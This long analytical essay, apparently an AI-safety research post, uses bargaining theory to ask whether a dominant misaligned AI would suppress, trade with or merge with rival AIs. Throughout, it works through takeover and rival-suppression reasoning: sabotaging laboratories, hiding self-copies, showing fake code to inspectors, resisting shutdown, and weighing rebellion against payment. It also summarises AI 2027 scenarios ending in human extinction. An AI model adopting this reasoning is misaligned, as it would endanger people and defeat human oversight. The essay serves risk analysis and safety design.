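The most obvious deal would be for the AI to leave people alone as long as they built no competitor. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein explains why such agreements are hard to reach. Some bargains change how strong each side will be later, and the stronger side can then demand new terms. His examples are bargains over an AI's right to improve itself and over a switch that lets humans turn it off. Allowing even a little self-improvement would make the AI stronger. Like Salib and Goldstein's model, his analysis leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, since they would have little to lose by fighting.

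A ban on new AIs is the same kind of bargain. People who keep their laboratories might one day build an ally strong enough to overrule the AI. Giving up the laboratories would remove their best chance of making the AI keep its side of the deal. A compromise that allowed small models would teach people some of what they needed to know to build a large one.

The AI would have good reason to doubt a human promise not to build a rival. People living under a misaligned AI would gain enormously from a well-aligned rival, so the worse it treated them, the more they would want to break the promise. No government can commit all the others, or people born a century later, to keeping it. And a secret project might need only one group willing to take the risk.

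The AI could reward people for keeping a promise not to build a rival. Suppose it supplied new medicines every year and stopped if it found a hidden laboratory. Most people would then have a reason to report neighbours who broke the promise, and the medicines would take a superintelligence almost no effort to make. A small group that wanted freedom more than medicine might still try to build a rival.

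Inspections would help more. People could hand over their advanced chips or let the AI check every data centre. The AI would then hardly need to trust them, but they would have given it the same control over compute that it might otherwise have seized. They would also have to trust the AI without being able to inspect it in return, unless it could bind itself. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. A dominant AI might therefore be able to prove that it would keep a deal, even though people couldn't offer it the same proof.

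## Could it tolerate, trade with or absorb a rival instead?

Another AI might be able to prove to a dominant AI that it will keep its side of a deal, which humans can't do. The two could then divide the world between them, or even merge, and the dominant AI would have less to fear from a rival. Whether it would settle for this depends partly on why anyone fights when they would lose less by making a deal, a question political scientists have long asked about states.

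### Why war is wasteful

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars destroy things both sides want. If the two sides can foresee roughly how a war would go, they can agree beforehand to a division similar to the one it would produce, and share what the fighting would have destroyed.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want everything within their reach, and count the total as 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes whatever is left, and the war destroys 0.2 of the total. In the formula used by Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, each side's expected share is its chance of winning multiplied by what the war leaves:

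- A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, which add up to only 0.80. If the two AIs agree that A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42, both do better than they would by fighting. The same is true of any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

The width of the range, 0.20, equals the share of the total that war would destroy. If war destroyed only 1% of the total, A would insist on at least 0.594 and B would concede at most 0.604, so a deal would gain them very little. An AI that could defeat its rival with almost no damage therefore has little reason to negotiate.

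This argument doesn't require the two sides to like each other, so it applies to misaligned AIs as well as to governments. But it only shows that a good deal exists, and the two sides still have to find it and keep to it.

### Why deals fail anyway

Each side may overestimate its chances. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.8, A will demand at least 0.72 and B at least 0.64, which together is more than there is to share. They could correct the mistake by revealing their capabilities to each other, but each gains by seeming stronger than it is, and some strengths disappear once the other side knows about them. Fearon's example is Japan in 1904, which knew far more about Russia's forces in Asia than Russia knew about Japan's. Telling the Russians how Japan planned to beat them would have helped them prevent it. An AI that planned to win mainly by exploiting undiscovered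 flaws in its rival's software would face the same difficulty, because the rival could repair any flaw it revealed.

The two AIs might also want something that only one of them can have, such as final authority over all the world's chips. Powell argues that this isn't a separate obstacle. They could draw lots, with a 60% chance for A and a 40% chance for B. A would then expect 0.60 instead of 0.48 from war, and B would expect 0.40 instead of 0.32. But the loser of the draw could still start a war, and the two AIs have no way to make it accept the result.

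This is a commitment problem, and it is most serious when one side is growing stronger. Let A be the dominant AI and B a newcomer whose chance of winning a fight will rise from 0.4 this year to 0.7 next year, and suppose fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. Next year B could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting, so A would have to give it at least that much and would keep at most 0.44. That is less than the 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 A can get by fighting today. B would promise now to settle for half, but once it is stronger it will have reason to ask for more. Fearon points out that A fights now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect B to attack.

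Powell derives a simple rule for this case. If d is the share that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the newcomer's chance of winning, two very patient sides can't reach a deal when:

**Δ(1 − d) > d**

| Share that war destroys | Deals fail if the newcomer's chance of winning rises by more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 percentage point |
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 33% | 50 percentage points |

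This makes peace between a dominant AI and a newcomer less likely. Dominance makes d small, at least at first, and an AI that can improve itself might make Δ large within weeks.

A big advantage to striking first causes the same problem. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Two superintelligences that could disable each other in seconds would be in much the same position.

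Giving B chips to keep the peace would raise the problem Goldstein described, in which a concession makes the other side strong enough to demand more. Powell shows that this needn't lead to war if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. If war would destroy 20% of the total, a deal would be sure to fail only if a single concession raised B's chance of winning by 25 percentage points or more. Handing over chips a few at a time might be safe, unless reaching a certain number would suddenly let B start improving itself.

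### Would AIs find it easier to make deals?

Better technology could solve part of the information problem. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country could in principle prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without disclosing where they are. An AI might similarly prove that it could do a certain amount of damage without showing how.

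More information doesn't always lead to peace, though. Powell notes that as Britain became surer of Hitler's aims during 1939, it became surer that it was unwilling to satisfy them. If two AIs, A and B, could read each other's plans perfectly, both might see that B was about to become much stronger, which is when A should attack.

Inspection would help more if it also let them make binding promises. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out how programs that can read each other could do this. Take the game that Salib and Goldstein used for humans and AIs, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program to choose its move, and the programs can read each other's text before they move. Suppose player A submits this program: *if the other program's text is identical to mine, leave it alone; otherwise,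 attack*.

If B submits the same program, neither side attacks and each gets 3,000. If B submits anything else, A attacks, and B gets at most 1,000. Neither can gain by changing its program, so peace is stable even though they play only once and no court enforces the result. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

That program is fragile, because two versions that differed by a single space would go to war. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so a small fraction of the time, say 5%, Oesterheld's program skips the simulation and cooperates. Eventually one of the nested simulations does this, the one above it copies the move, and so on up to the real players, who then cooperate too.

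Today's AIs consist of billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read as a set of rules, so they couldn't yet use either program with each other. Superintelligences might understand each other's workings much better. Scott Alexander, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, asks in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* whether AIs could even agree to edit each other's weights so that both would want to comply with a treaty.

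Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list mutual simulation and transparency among the most promising ways to build trust between AIs. But they also consider the ability to make commitments dangerous, because an AI that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, and it may commit by mistake to something it can't take back. They therefore propose, among other things, limiting AIs' power to commit. Jesse Clifton, a co-author who has also written on conflict between AIs, has pointed out that an agent may hesitate to bind itself if it suspects that its model of the world is wrong. Two superintelligences meeting for the first time would have good reason to suspect this.

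### Hidden copies, faked code and fast growth

A program equilibrium assumes that the program being inspected is the one that will act. But AIs can copy themselves. A could let B inspect a peaceful copy in its main data centre while a second copy, which has promised nothing, runs on rented servers in another country. To rule this out, B would have to search every place where A might be running.

A could also show B fake code, or real code with a trap in it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that rewrites its own goal so that its makers will trust it. Later it worries that its earlier self may have planted a mechanism to restore the old goal and then falsified its memories, so it spends a lot of computing power searching itself for that mechanism. If an AI can't easily be sure about its own code, a rival will have even more trouble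 verifying it.

Rapid growth would make any inspection go out of date. In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed forecast written as a story, AIs at the leading company make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that speed, if B checked a promise last week, the AI that made it has since had the equivalent of a year to find a way around it. Miller and his co-authors imagine the same problem in alliances of superintelligences, where any member that gets smarter also gets better at betraying its partners.

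Some of these problems would shrink if both AIs stopped growing while they negotiated, but each would have to verify that the other had stopped. This is easier than verifying the other's intentions, though small data centres could still escape notice.

### Building a joint successor

The two AIs could avoid having to trust each other indefinitely by building a new AI together, giving it everything they own and shutting themselves down. Both would watch every step of its construction, so neither would need to prove what its own code contained. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI, argued in 2019 that AIs may be able to coordinate much more easily than people by merging like this. Human organisations put a lot of effort into getting people with different interests to work together, whereas a merged AI would have a single combined goal.

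The usual proposal is that the successor should maximise a weighted sum of the two original goals:

**w × (A's score) + (1 − w) × (B's score)**

The scores need a common scale, because there is no natural exchange rate between paperclips and digits of pi. One convention gives each AI's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best outcome a score of 1. The AIs then bargain over the weight w. Neither will accept a weight that leaves it worse off than war would, so a stronger AI can insist on a higher weight for its own score.

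Suppose both AIs want as much as possible of the same resource and give A's goal a weight of 0.58, hoping to get the 58–42 split from earlier. The successor would put all of the resource toward A's goal, because each unit adds 0.58 to the total if it goes to A's goal and only 0.42 if it goes to B's. B would do better to fight. To get the intended split, the AIs would have to write it into the successor as a fixed rule or give the successor a goal with diminishing returns.

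The weighted sum works much better if the two AIs want different things. Suppose A would achieve 0.9 of its goal by having all the world's metal and 0.1 by having all its energy, while B would achieve 0.1 from the metal and 0.9 from the energy. If they split both resources equally, each achieves half its goal. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would use all the metal for A's goal and all the energy for B's, and each would achieve 0.9 of its goal. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same result, so the two AIs would have little reason to argue over the weights.

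To merge, however, the AIs would have to know what they wanted. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned system Agent-4 has conflicting drives and can't decide which are its real goals. It puts off the question and designs its successor, Agent-5, simply to make the world safe for Agent-4. An AI like this could give a merged system only a rough summary of its goals, and might lose whatever the summary left out.

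### When the two AIs disagree about the facts

Fixed weights are best only if the two AIs have the same beliefs. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that if their beliefs differ, both will prefer at the outset to let the weights change. Whenever the successor observes something new, it multiplies each goal's weight by the probability that the AI that originally had that goal gave to the observation.

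For example, suppose the two goals start with equal weights and the successor is about to try a new kind of reactor. A gave the reactor a 0.9 probability of working, and B gave it 0.3.

| Result | A's goal | B's goal | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor works | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 75% and 25% |
| The reactor fails | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 12.5% and 87.5% |

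In effect, the two AIs are making a bet. A thinks the reactor will probably work and B thinks it will probably fail, so each expects its own weight to rise to about 69% on average. Both are therefore happy to agree.

But one of them will be disappointed, and repeated disappointments could be ruinous. If five experiments like this all succeeded, B's goal would have less than 0.5% of the weight, and B would have done better to fight. If B had kept a hidden copy of itself, that copy would now have a strong reason to break the agreement, so the merger would have brought back the commitment problem it was meant to solve.

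This may matter less for superintelligences than for people. Fearon cites an argument that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so AIs that pooled everything they knew might have little left to disagree about. But different training could still leave them with different starting assumptions, and two AIs preparing for a possible war have reasons to keep some information secret.

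### The bargain in *AI 2027*

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, two rival AIs merge. Agent-5 has gained control of the American AI effort, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, has built a misaligned superintelligence of its own. By 2029 both countries have enormous arsenals of AI-designed weapons, and they ask their AIs to help negotiate a peace. The treaty replaces both AIs with a new one called Consensus-1. The two AIs have designed it as a compromise between their own goals, although it is supposed to serve both countries. Both countries install new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

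Agent-5's purpose includes eliminating threats to Agent-4, yet it makes a deal with the greatest threat, the Chinese AI. Fearon's argument predicts this, because the Chinese AI already exists and a nuclear-armed state protects it, so a war would destroy much of what both AIs want. They also lose little by the deal, because most of what they give up belongs to humans.

The merger leaves only one AI running, so it is not really an example of tolerance. Each partner has got rid of its strongest rival by agreement, and the new chips make it very hard for anyone to build another. People who might have hoped that a second superintelligence would restrain the first are as badly off as if Agent-5 had won a war.

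*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, an early-2026 variation on the same story, explores how such a deal might work in more detail. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, face a third, Elara-3, that is loyal to the United States and would probably defeat them. They estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, but they still get three-quarters of outer space (50% for Deep-2 and 25% for Agent-4), because Elara-3 cares about the people who would die in a war and doesn't want to risk losing everything. In Fearon's terms, Elara-3 has higher costs of war, so it will accept a smaller share to avoid one. Caring about human lives could therefore make an AI easier to exploit.

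The three AIs then design their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement. It takes almost a year to make enough of the special chips. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. They hope that hidden sites hold less than 5% of the total. Even then, the AIs aren't certain that Consensus-1 has the goals they tried to give it.

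Both scenarios are fiction with invented outcomes, so they aren't evidence of how likely a deal is. They do show what a deal might require. In each one, the AIs can't keep their agreement unless they also control who trains new AIs, because a newcomer could upset any division they had settled on. Two AIs at peace with each other would therefore still want to prevent a third.

### An unbuilt rival can't bargain

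In both stories the rival already exists and can do serious damage in a war, which is the main reason to offer it anything. An AI that nobody has built yet can't threaten anyone, and a dominant AI can keep it from being built without fighting a war.

In the simple model used earlier to weigh prevention, an attempt to prevent rivals was worth 0.94 to the dominant AI, after allowing for its cost and a 5% chance of disaster. Compare that with the deal in which A keeps 0.58:

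- **B already exists.** A can fight for an expected 0.48 or make a deal for 0.58, so it should make the deal.
- **B doesn't exist yet.** A can prevent it and expect 0.94, or let it appear and then make a deal for 0.58, so it should prevent it.

If B had only a 50% chance of ever appearing, doing nothing would be worth 0.79, which is still less than 0.94. Even the best deal in the bargaining range leaves A with 0.68. Better methods of inspection and commitment can help the two AIs avoid a war, but A still has to hand over a share.

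The dominant AI might also have to make deals with later rivals. If ten rivals appeared one after another and each took a tenth of what it had left, it would end up with about 35% of what it started with. A reputation for generous settlements might even encourage people to build more rivals.

Miller and his co-authors similarly argue that an AI among powerful equals may change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner, and that in a sufficiently competitive world, AIs might all end up with nearly the same goals. But an AI that is far stronger than everyone else doesn't need anyone's trust, so it has no reason to change. It would stay in that position by preventing all rivals. If it let one grow, it might later have to give up part of its goal as well as part of its resources.

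A rival's human builders could try to bargain for it before it exists, but they would run into the problems with human promises described earlier. Some decision theorists think an agent can also cooperate with others whose behaviour it can only predict. On this view, A might allow B to be built if A could predict that B would repay the favour. But B would have to add more to A's goal than it took away, and A could probably get the same help from an AI that shared its own goals.

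### When tolerance still wins

If there is an even chance that a rival appears, and a deal with it would leave A with 0.58, A should leave potential rivals alone when prevention has more than a 20% chance of backfiring. An AI whose sabotage could start a nuclear war, or one that people could still switch off, might well face odds like that. If it expected no deal, it would accept a bigger risk to prevent a rival.

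It is too late to prevent a rival that is already strong, but peace with it may require too much spending on defence. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In the example with A and B, a peace that gives A 0.58 is worse for A than war if A has to spend more than about 17% of its share on defence, assuming the winner of a war would need no defences afterwards. Merging would remove that expense, which gives two well-armed AIs a reason to prefer it to living side by side.

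The dominant AI, A, might also suspect that a rival is hiding somewhere. If A sabotaged laboratories, a hidden rival would see how A treats competitors and might decide to strike. Bostrom's warning about AIs that don't know whether they have rivals applies here. Suppose a hidden rival would fight A if it saw A attacking others but would otherwise make a deal. With the numbers used so far, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that such a rival exists. If war would destroy 80% of everything instead of 20%, the threshold falls to about 31%. So a weak suspicion wouldn't usually be enough reason to hold back, but a fairly strong one might be if the war would be devastating.

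Finally, the goals may be compatible. In the example with metal and energy, A would keep 0.9 of its goal after a merger. If B has an even chance of appearing, not intervening is worth 0.95 to A on average, slightly more than the 0.94 from prevention. Sharing is also easier for an AI that needs only modest resources. If B could do something useful that A couldn't, A might want someone to build it.

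However, A would have to know B's goals before it could count on this. A could let a laboratory carry on until its new model was nearly finished, then inspect the model and destroy it only if its goals conflicted with A's. This would be less destructive than stopping every project, but A would need access to every laboratory that might succeed and the power to shut any of them down.

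## Would an AI with limited goals bother to suppress rivals?

An AI's goals can be limited in several ways, and some of these limits hardly reduce its reason to prevent rivals. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips, or one tidy warehouse, would still lose much less than an AI with a use for every atom if it had to share the world with a second superintelligence, so it seems odd to expect it to sabotage laboratories or seize the world's chips.

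### Seven kinds of limit

| Limit | What it means | Effect on the reason to prevent rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | The AI's score for the world has a maximum | None by itself, since reaching the maximum may take everything |
| Satiable goal | Modest resources satisfy the goal almost fully | Ends competition for resources, but not the fear of damage |
| Diminishing returns | Each extra unit of resources adds less than the last | Makes sharing easier, but ruin is as bad as ever |
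| Risk aversion | The AI prefers a likely modest result to an unlikely huge one | Discourages risky attacks, but may favour safe ones |
| Deadline | Nothing after a certain date matters | Removes the concern about rivals that would arrive later |
| Small place | Only one region matters | Little, if a rival elsewhere could reach that region |
| "Good enough" rule | The AI accepts any plan that passes a threshold | Hard to predict, since both attacking and doing nothing may pass |

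An AI can have bounded utility without having a satiable goal. If it scores the world by the fraction of the galaxy it has turned into paperclips, its utility can't exceed 1, but it still wants the whole galaxy. The simple model used earlier to weigh prevention already scores complete success as 1, so bounding the AI's utility changes nothing in that model.

Diminishing returns do more to weaken the motive for suppressing rivals. Suppose an AI could eventually control 10²⁰ times the smallest useful amount of resources, and values every tenfold increase equally. Giving half of everything to a rival would lose it only about 0.3 of its twenty tenfold increases, or 1.5% of its total score. If there is an even chance that a rival appears, the expected loss is 0.75%, so the AI should tolerate rivals if preventing them carries a 5% chance of disaster. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally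 would have an expected loss of 25% and should prevent them. But if the rival would leave the AI with nothing, either kind of AI would lose its whole score, and diminishing returns would make no difference.

Risk aversion can look much like having limited goals. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that someone who takes a small certain sum over a chance of a fortune may dislike uncertainty or simply have no use for a fortune. The difference matters when the AI is already dominant. An AI with no use for more has nothing to gain from conquest except protection, while one that dislikes uncertainty may want to eliminate anything unpredictable, including a rival.

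An AI whose goal has a deadline can ignore some rivals. If it cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end of this year, a laboratory that needs two more years is no threat to it. Impatience has a similar effect. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would never give up a period's reward to seize control, however likely humans were to switch it off. But an AI with a deadline may still attack a competitor that might finish in time, and may do so in a hurry.

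Of the ways an AI's goals could be limited, caring only about a small place does the least to remove its reason to suppress rivals. An AI that wants to keep one warehouse in order has to worry about anything that could interfere with it, and a rival superintelligence could do so from almost anywhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that an AI can also benefit from taking resources from regions it doesn't care about. If the AI places no value on anything outside the warehouse, damage elsewhere, however great, won't count against a plan that makes the warehouse slightly safer.

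### The AI that keeps counting its paperclips

The best-known argument that limiting an AI's goals doesn't help comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI still can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors might be faulty or it might have miscounted. It can always raise its chance of success a little by counting again, and then by building more computers to check its reasoning.

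Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake after the first count, and that each further check cuts this to a tenth. The sixth of these checks raises its chance of success by less than a billionth. A person wouldn't spend an afternoon on that, but the AI has nothing else to do with its time, so it would still run the check.

After counting its paperclips a few more times, the AI is almost sure that they exist today. If its goal is for them to *go on* existing, most of the remaining doubt is about whether someone will melt them down. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a future superintelligence does so is a million times greater than a 1 in a billion chance of a miscount. The AI should therefore turn its attention from recounting to whatever might destroy the paperclips, including a rival.

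This extension depends on the wording of the goal. If the AI only wants to *have made* a million paperclips, it doesn't matter what happens to them afterwards, and a rival could interfere only by corrupting the AI's records or stopping it before it had finished checking. If the AI also wants to preserve the paperclips, it needs the same amount of steel but has a lasting reason to worry about rivals.

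Recounting paperclips is almost perfectly safe, but attacking a laboratory might provoke a war in which the AI loses the paperclips it already has. Bostrom's argument shows that an AI might never run out of reasons to act, but not that it would choose a dangerous action to remove a tiny doubt.

A designer could try to make the AI stop by penalizing effort. If each action reduced its score by a millionth, the AI would stop counting once another check would raise its score by less than that. It would also ignore very unlikely rivals. But a short message that persuades a government to close its laboratories takes almost no effort, so the penalty has to reflect how much an action disrupts the world, which is hard to measure.

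### How much would a rival threaten a modest goal?

The inequality derived earlier, r(1 − k) > f + c, compares what an AI expects to lose to rivals with the risk (f) and cost (c) of preventing them. If the chance of a rival (r) is 0.5, the highest f + c worth accepting depends on k, the share of its goal that the AI would keep:

| What a rival would do to the AI's goal | k | Highest f + c worth accepting |
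|---|---|---|
| Leave it 99.9% satisfied | 0.999 | 0.0005 |
| Have a 1 in 100 chance of ruining it | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Have a 1 in 5 chance of ruining it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ruin it for certain | 0 | 0.5 |

An AI that expects a rival to leave its goal 99.9% satisfied should accept a risk of at most 1 in 2,000 to prevent that rival. If the rival has a one-in-five chance of ruining the goal, the AI should accept a risk of up to 1 in 10. The AI wants only a million paperclips in both cases, so the risk it should accept depends on how much the rival threatens them.

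An AI with modest goals also gives up less to prevent rivals. If it needs only a few tonnes of steel for its paperclips but controls the world's factories, it can spend nearly all of its resources on watching laboratories and still make every paperclip it wants. Its sacrifice, c, is then almost zero, and the decision depends on how r(1 − k) compares with the chance of disaster, f. For a dominant AI, f might be very low. If it were 1 in 10,000, the AI should prevent even a rival that would leave it 99.9% satisfied.

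However, an AI with limited goals has options that would be useless to an AI that wanted everything. It could bury its paperclips, send some into space or make many spare sets. If a rival had an independent one-in-five chance of finding each of three hiding places, it would find all three less than 1% of the time. A superintelligence that searched deliberately would do better, because a method that found one hiding place would probably help it find the others. Even so, hiding paperclips attracts less attention than closing every AI laboratory on Earth and is less likely to start a war.

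The answer depends largely on what the rival wants. Two AIs that each need a few tonnes of steel have no reason to fight unless each fears that the other will attack to protect itself. A rival with a use for every atom is much more dangerous, since it might eventually take the Earth apart, including any paperclips the AI with limited goals had buried. That AI would then depend on the rival having at least a slight reason to spare its paperclips, just as humans in Christiano's argument depend on an AI having at least a slight reason to keep them alive.

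An AI whose goal needed only one warehouse might inspect new models and stop only those with ambitious goals. If it couldn't see inside every laboratory, it might find it safer to stop all new models, and humans would then lose the ability to build new AIs.

### Would an AI that accepts "good enough" stay that way?

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any sufficiently good result, while a maximiser always looks for the best one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten, because the expected number is then at least 0.9 × 10 = 9. It has no reason to make more or to "obsessively count" the ones it has.

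Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself may not remain one. Suppose it is looking for a plan that will get it nine paperclips. A maximiser with the same values would do at least as well on average, because it never passes up a better option. Rewriting itself as a maximiser may also be simpler than working out a detailed plan. The satisficer can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the details to its new self, which would not stop at nine paperclips and would have all the usual reasons to prevent rivals.

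The same thing could happen without self-modification. A satisficer might build a second AI to get its paperclips and never tell it to stop, because once the satisficer has enough, it has no reason to. People would then face an ambitious AI, even though the one that built it had a limited goal.

Armstrong's title overstates his argument. A satisficer that can reach its target by making ten paperclips by hand has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser. Both plans are good enough, and which one it picks depends on details that the definition of a satisficer leaves out, such as the order in which it considers them. Armstrong later wrote about this gap in two March 2015 posts, one on satisficers' undefined behaviour and another on defining a limited satisficer. Both are in LessWrong's *Satisficer* collection.

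A satisficer might also hesitate to become a maximiser because, as Salib argues, the new maximiser could have different goals. The change could also provoke an attack if humans or other AIs were watching for maximisers. So it is safer to say that a "good enough" rule *permits* an AI to suppress rivals than that it gives the AI a motive to do so.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to make dangerous choices rare instead of merely optional. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her design, the quantilizer, as an error-tolerant alternative to a maximiser. It needs a source of ordinary actions, such as a record of what people do when given the same task, and it works in three steps:

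1. It considers the actions that the source might take, along with how likely the source is to take each one.
2. It ranks them by how well they would serve its goal.
3. It picks one at random from the best few per cent, with likelier actions still more likely.

If the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of actions, no action can become more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the source distribution. Suppose that one in a million people asked to run a paperclip factory would try to sabotage every AI laboratory. A quantilizer that draws on those people's actions would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in each decision, whereas a maximiser would do so every time if it ranked sabotage highest.

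A one-in-10,000 risk is still worrying if the AI makes many such decisions, because the chance of at least one attack over 10,000 independent decisions could be as high as 63%. A designer can let the quantilizer choose from the top 10% instead, which cuts the risk tenfold but makes the AI less effective. The LessWrong introduction *Explained Simply* describes this trade-off and calls quantilizers "just theoretical right now".

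A quantilizer's behaviour also depends on whose actions it imitates. Few factory managers would attack an AI laboratory, but many AI engineers would try to build a more powerful AI, so a quantilizer that imitated engineers might build a maximiser quite often.

### AIs that would rather be paid

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed than an overwhelmingly powerful one, and it also has a weaker motive to attack, because it could lose whatever it would have gained by cooperating.

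If a successful attack is worth 1, a failed attack is worth 0 and cooperation is worth C, the AI should attack only when its chance of success is greater than C. An AI that would get half of what it wants from cooperation should attack if its chance of success is above 50%, while one that would get 99.9% should attack only if its chance is above 99.9%. Shulman therefore suggests making credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI would get from cooperation and from conquest and, if people can't make reliably safe AIs, building ones whose demands they could satisfy with few resources.

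Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, works out what this might cost. Take a misaligned AI that values every unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it peaceful, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill would prefer AIs whose utility from wealth w, in dollars, is roughly:

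**u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)**

This curve rises quickly and then flattens out. An AI with $100 already has 63% of the highest possible utility, and with $500 it has more than 99%. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe but thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebellion then has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5, while cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × u(x), where x is the payment. Cooperation becomes the better choice once x is about $394. Spread over time, that is a wage of about ten cents a day.

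The exact shape of the curve isn't critical. If the AI were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the offer would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be good value for a superintelligence's work. But an AI that is too risk-averse may prefer near certainty of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

Armstrong's argument also doesn't apply to this kind of risk aversion. The AI already maximises a quantity, though one that levels off, so it gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Its preferences are consistent, and they don't change as it gets richer or faces the same choice many times. Thornley and MacAskill conclude that an AI would probably not reason itself into abandoning them, even though preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks silly to us.

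Alex Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published by Redwood Research, makes a similar suggestion for AIs that already want something easy to provide. Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Most hungry people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger does little harm in a society where everyone can get a meal. If an AI wants high marks for its work, developers could give it nearly full marks whenever they don't catch it undermining their control.

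Suppose an AI's goals are easy to satisfy and its developers give it 99% of what it wants. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that they will continue. If it is 90% confident of that, the threshold is about 89%. An AI that distrusts its developers would attempt a takeover at a much lower chance of success, so their record of keeping promises matters more than how generous their offer is.

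Mallen's main worry is that an AI with wants that are easy to satisfy may have other wants too. If an AI is 90% interested in high marks and 10% interested in power, then satisfying the first interest leaves it free to concentrate on the second. Some wants also only seem easy to satisfy. High marks are easy to give, but an AI that wants them so that its training will give it lasting influence really wants power.

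### Why payment may fail once the AI is dominant

Forethought and Redwood Research both concede that their proposals stop working against an overwhelmingly powerful AI. Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI will cooperate when it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, but accepts that this may not hold for an AI that is nearly certain to win. Redwood Research finds it somewhat implausible that a vastly superintelligent AI would be content under human control unless it was mostly aligned. The dominant AI in the argument about rivals is, by definition, this powerful.

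Risk aversion can even give an AI a reason to take control. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and is strongly averse to red ones, in a world with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would produce 2,000 red ones. If the AI rebels, with a 50% chance of success, it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10%. But if it cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, and it has a 51% chance of being paid money it can use to make some blue paperclips as partial compensation. The chance of a catastrophe without compensation is then only 9.8%. The AI is so averse to that worst outcome that it narrowly prefers to cooperate.

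Now suppose that the catastrophe is a hostile rival, and that the AI has a 95% chance of taking control and preventing it. Rebellion leaves only a 1% chance of the worst outcome, compared with the same 9.8% from cooperation. The AI should rebel, this time because it is risk-averse. The effect of risk aversion on rival prevention thus depends on whether attacking or waiting is riskier, and for a dominant AI, waiting may well be riskier.

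The proposals might still prevent this situation from arising. An AI that is content with its wages while it is weak may never try to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought also hopes that people could pay such AIs to reveal their real goals and to help align later, more powerful systems. Limited goals would then be most useful before any AI could suppress its rivals.

### AIs that don't mind being switched off

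Thornley has also worked on a different kind of limit, under which an AI would have preferences only between futures in which it is switched off at the same time. If it will be switched off on Friday, it would rather make eight paperclips by then than five. But it has no preference between making five before a Monday shutdown and making eight before a Friday one. Thornley argues that such an AI wouldn't spend resources to delay or hasten its shutdown. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this.

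This limit would remove one of the main reasons to fear a rival. If all a second AI could do was switch the first one off, the first would have no reason to spend resources stopping it. Developers could also replace the AI with a newer model without making it hostile, so it would no longer see the laboratory's next model as much of a threat.

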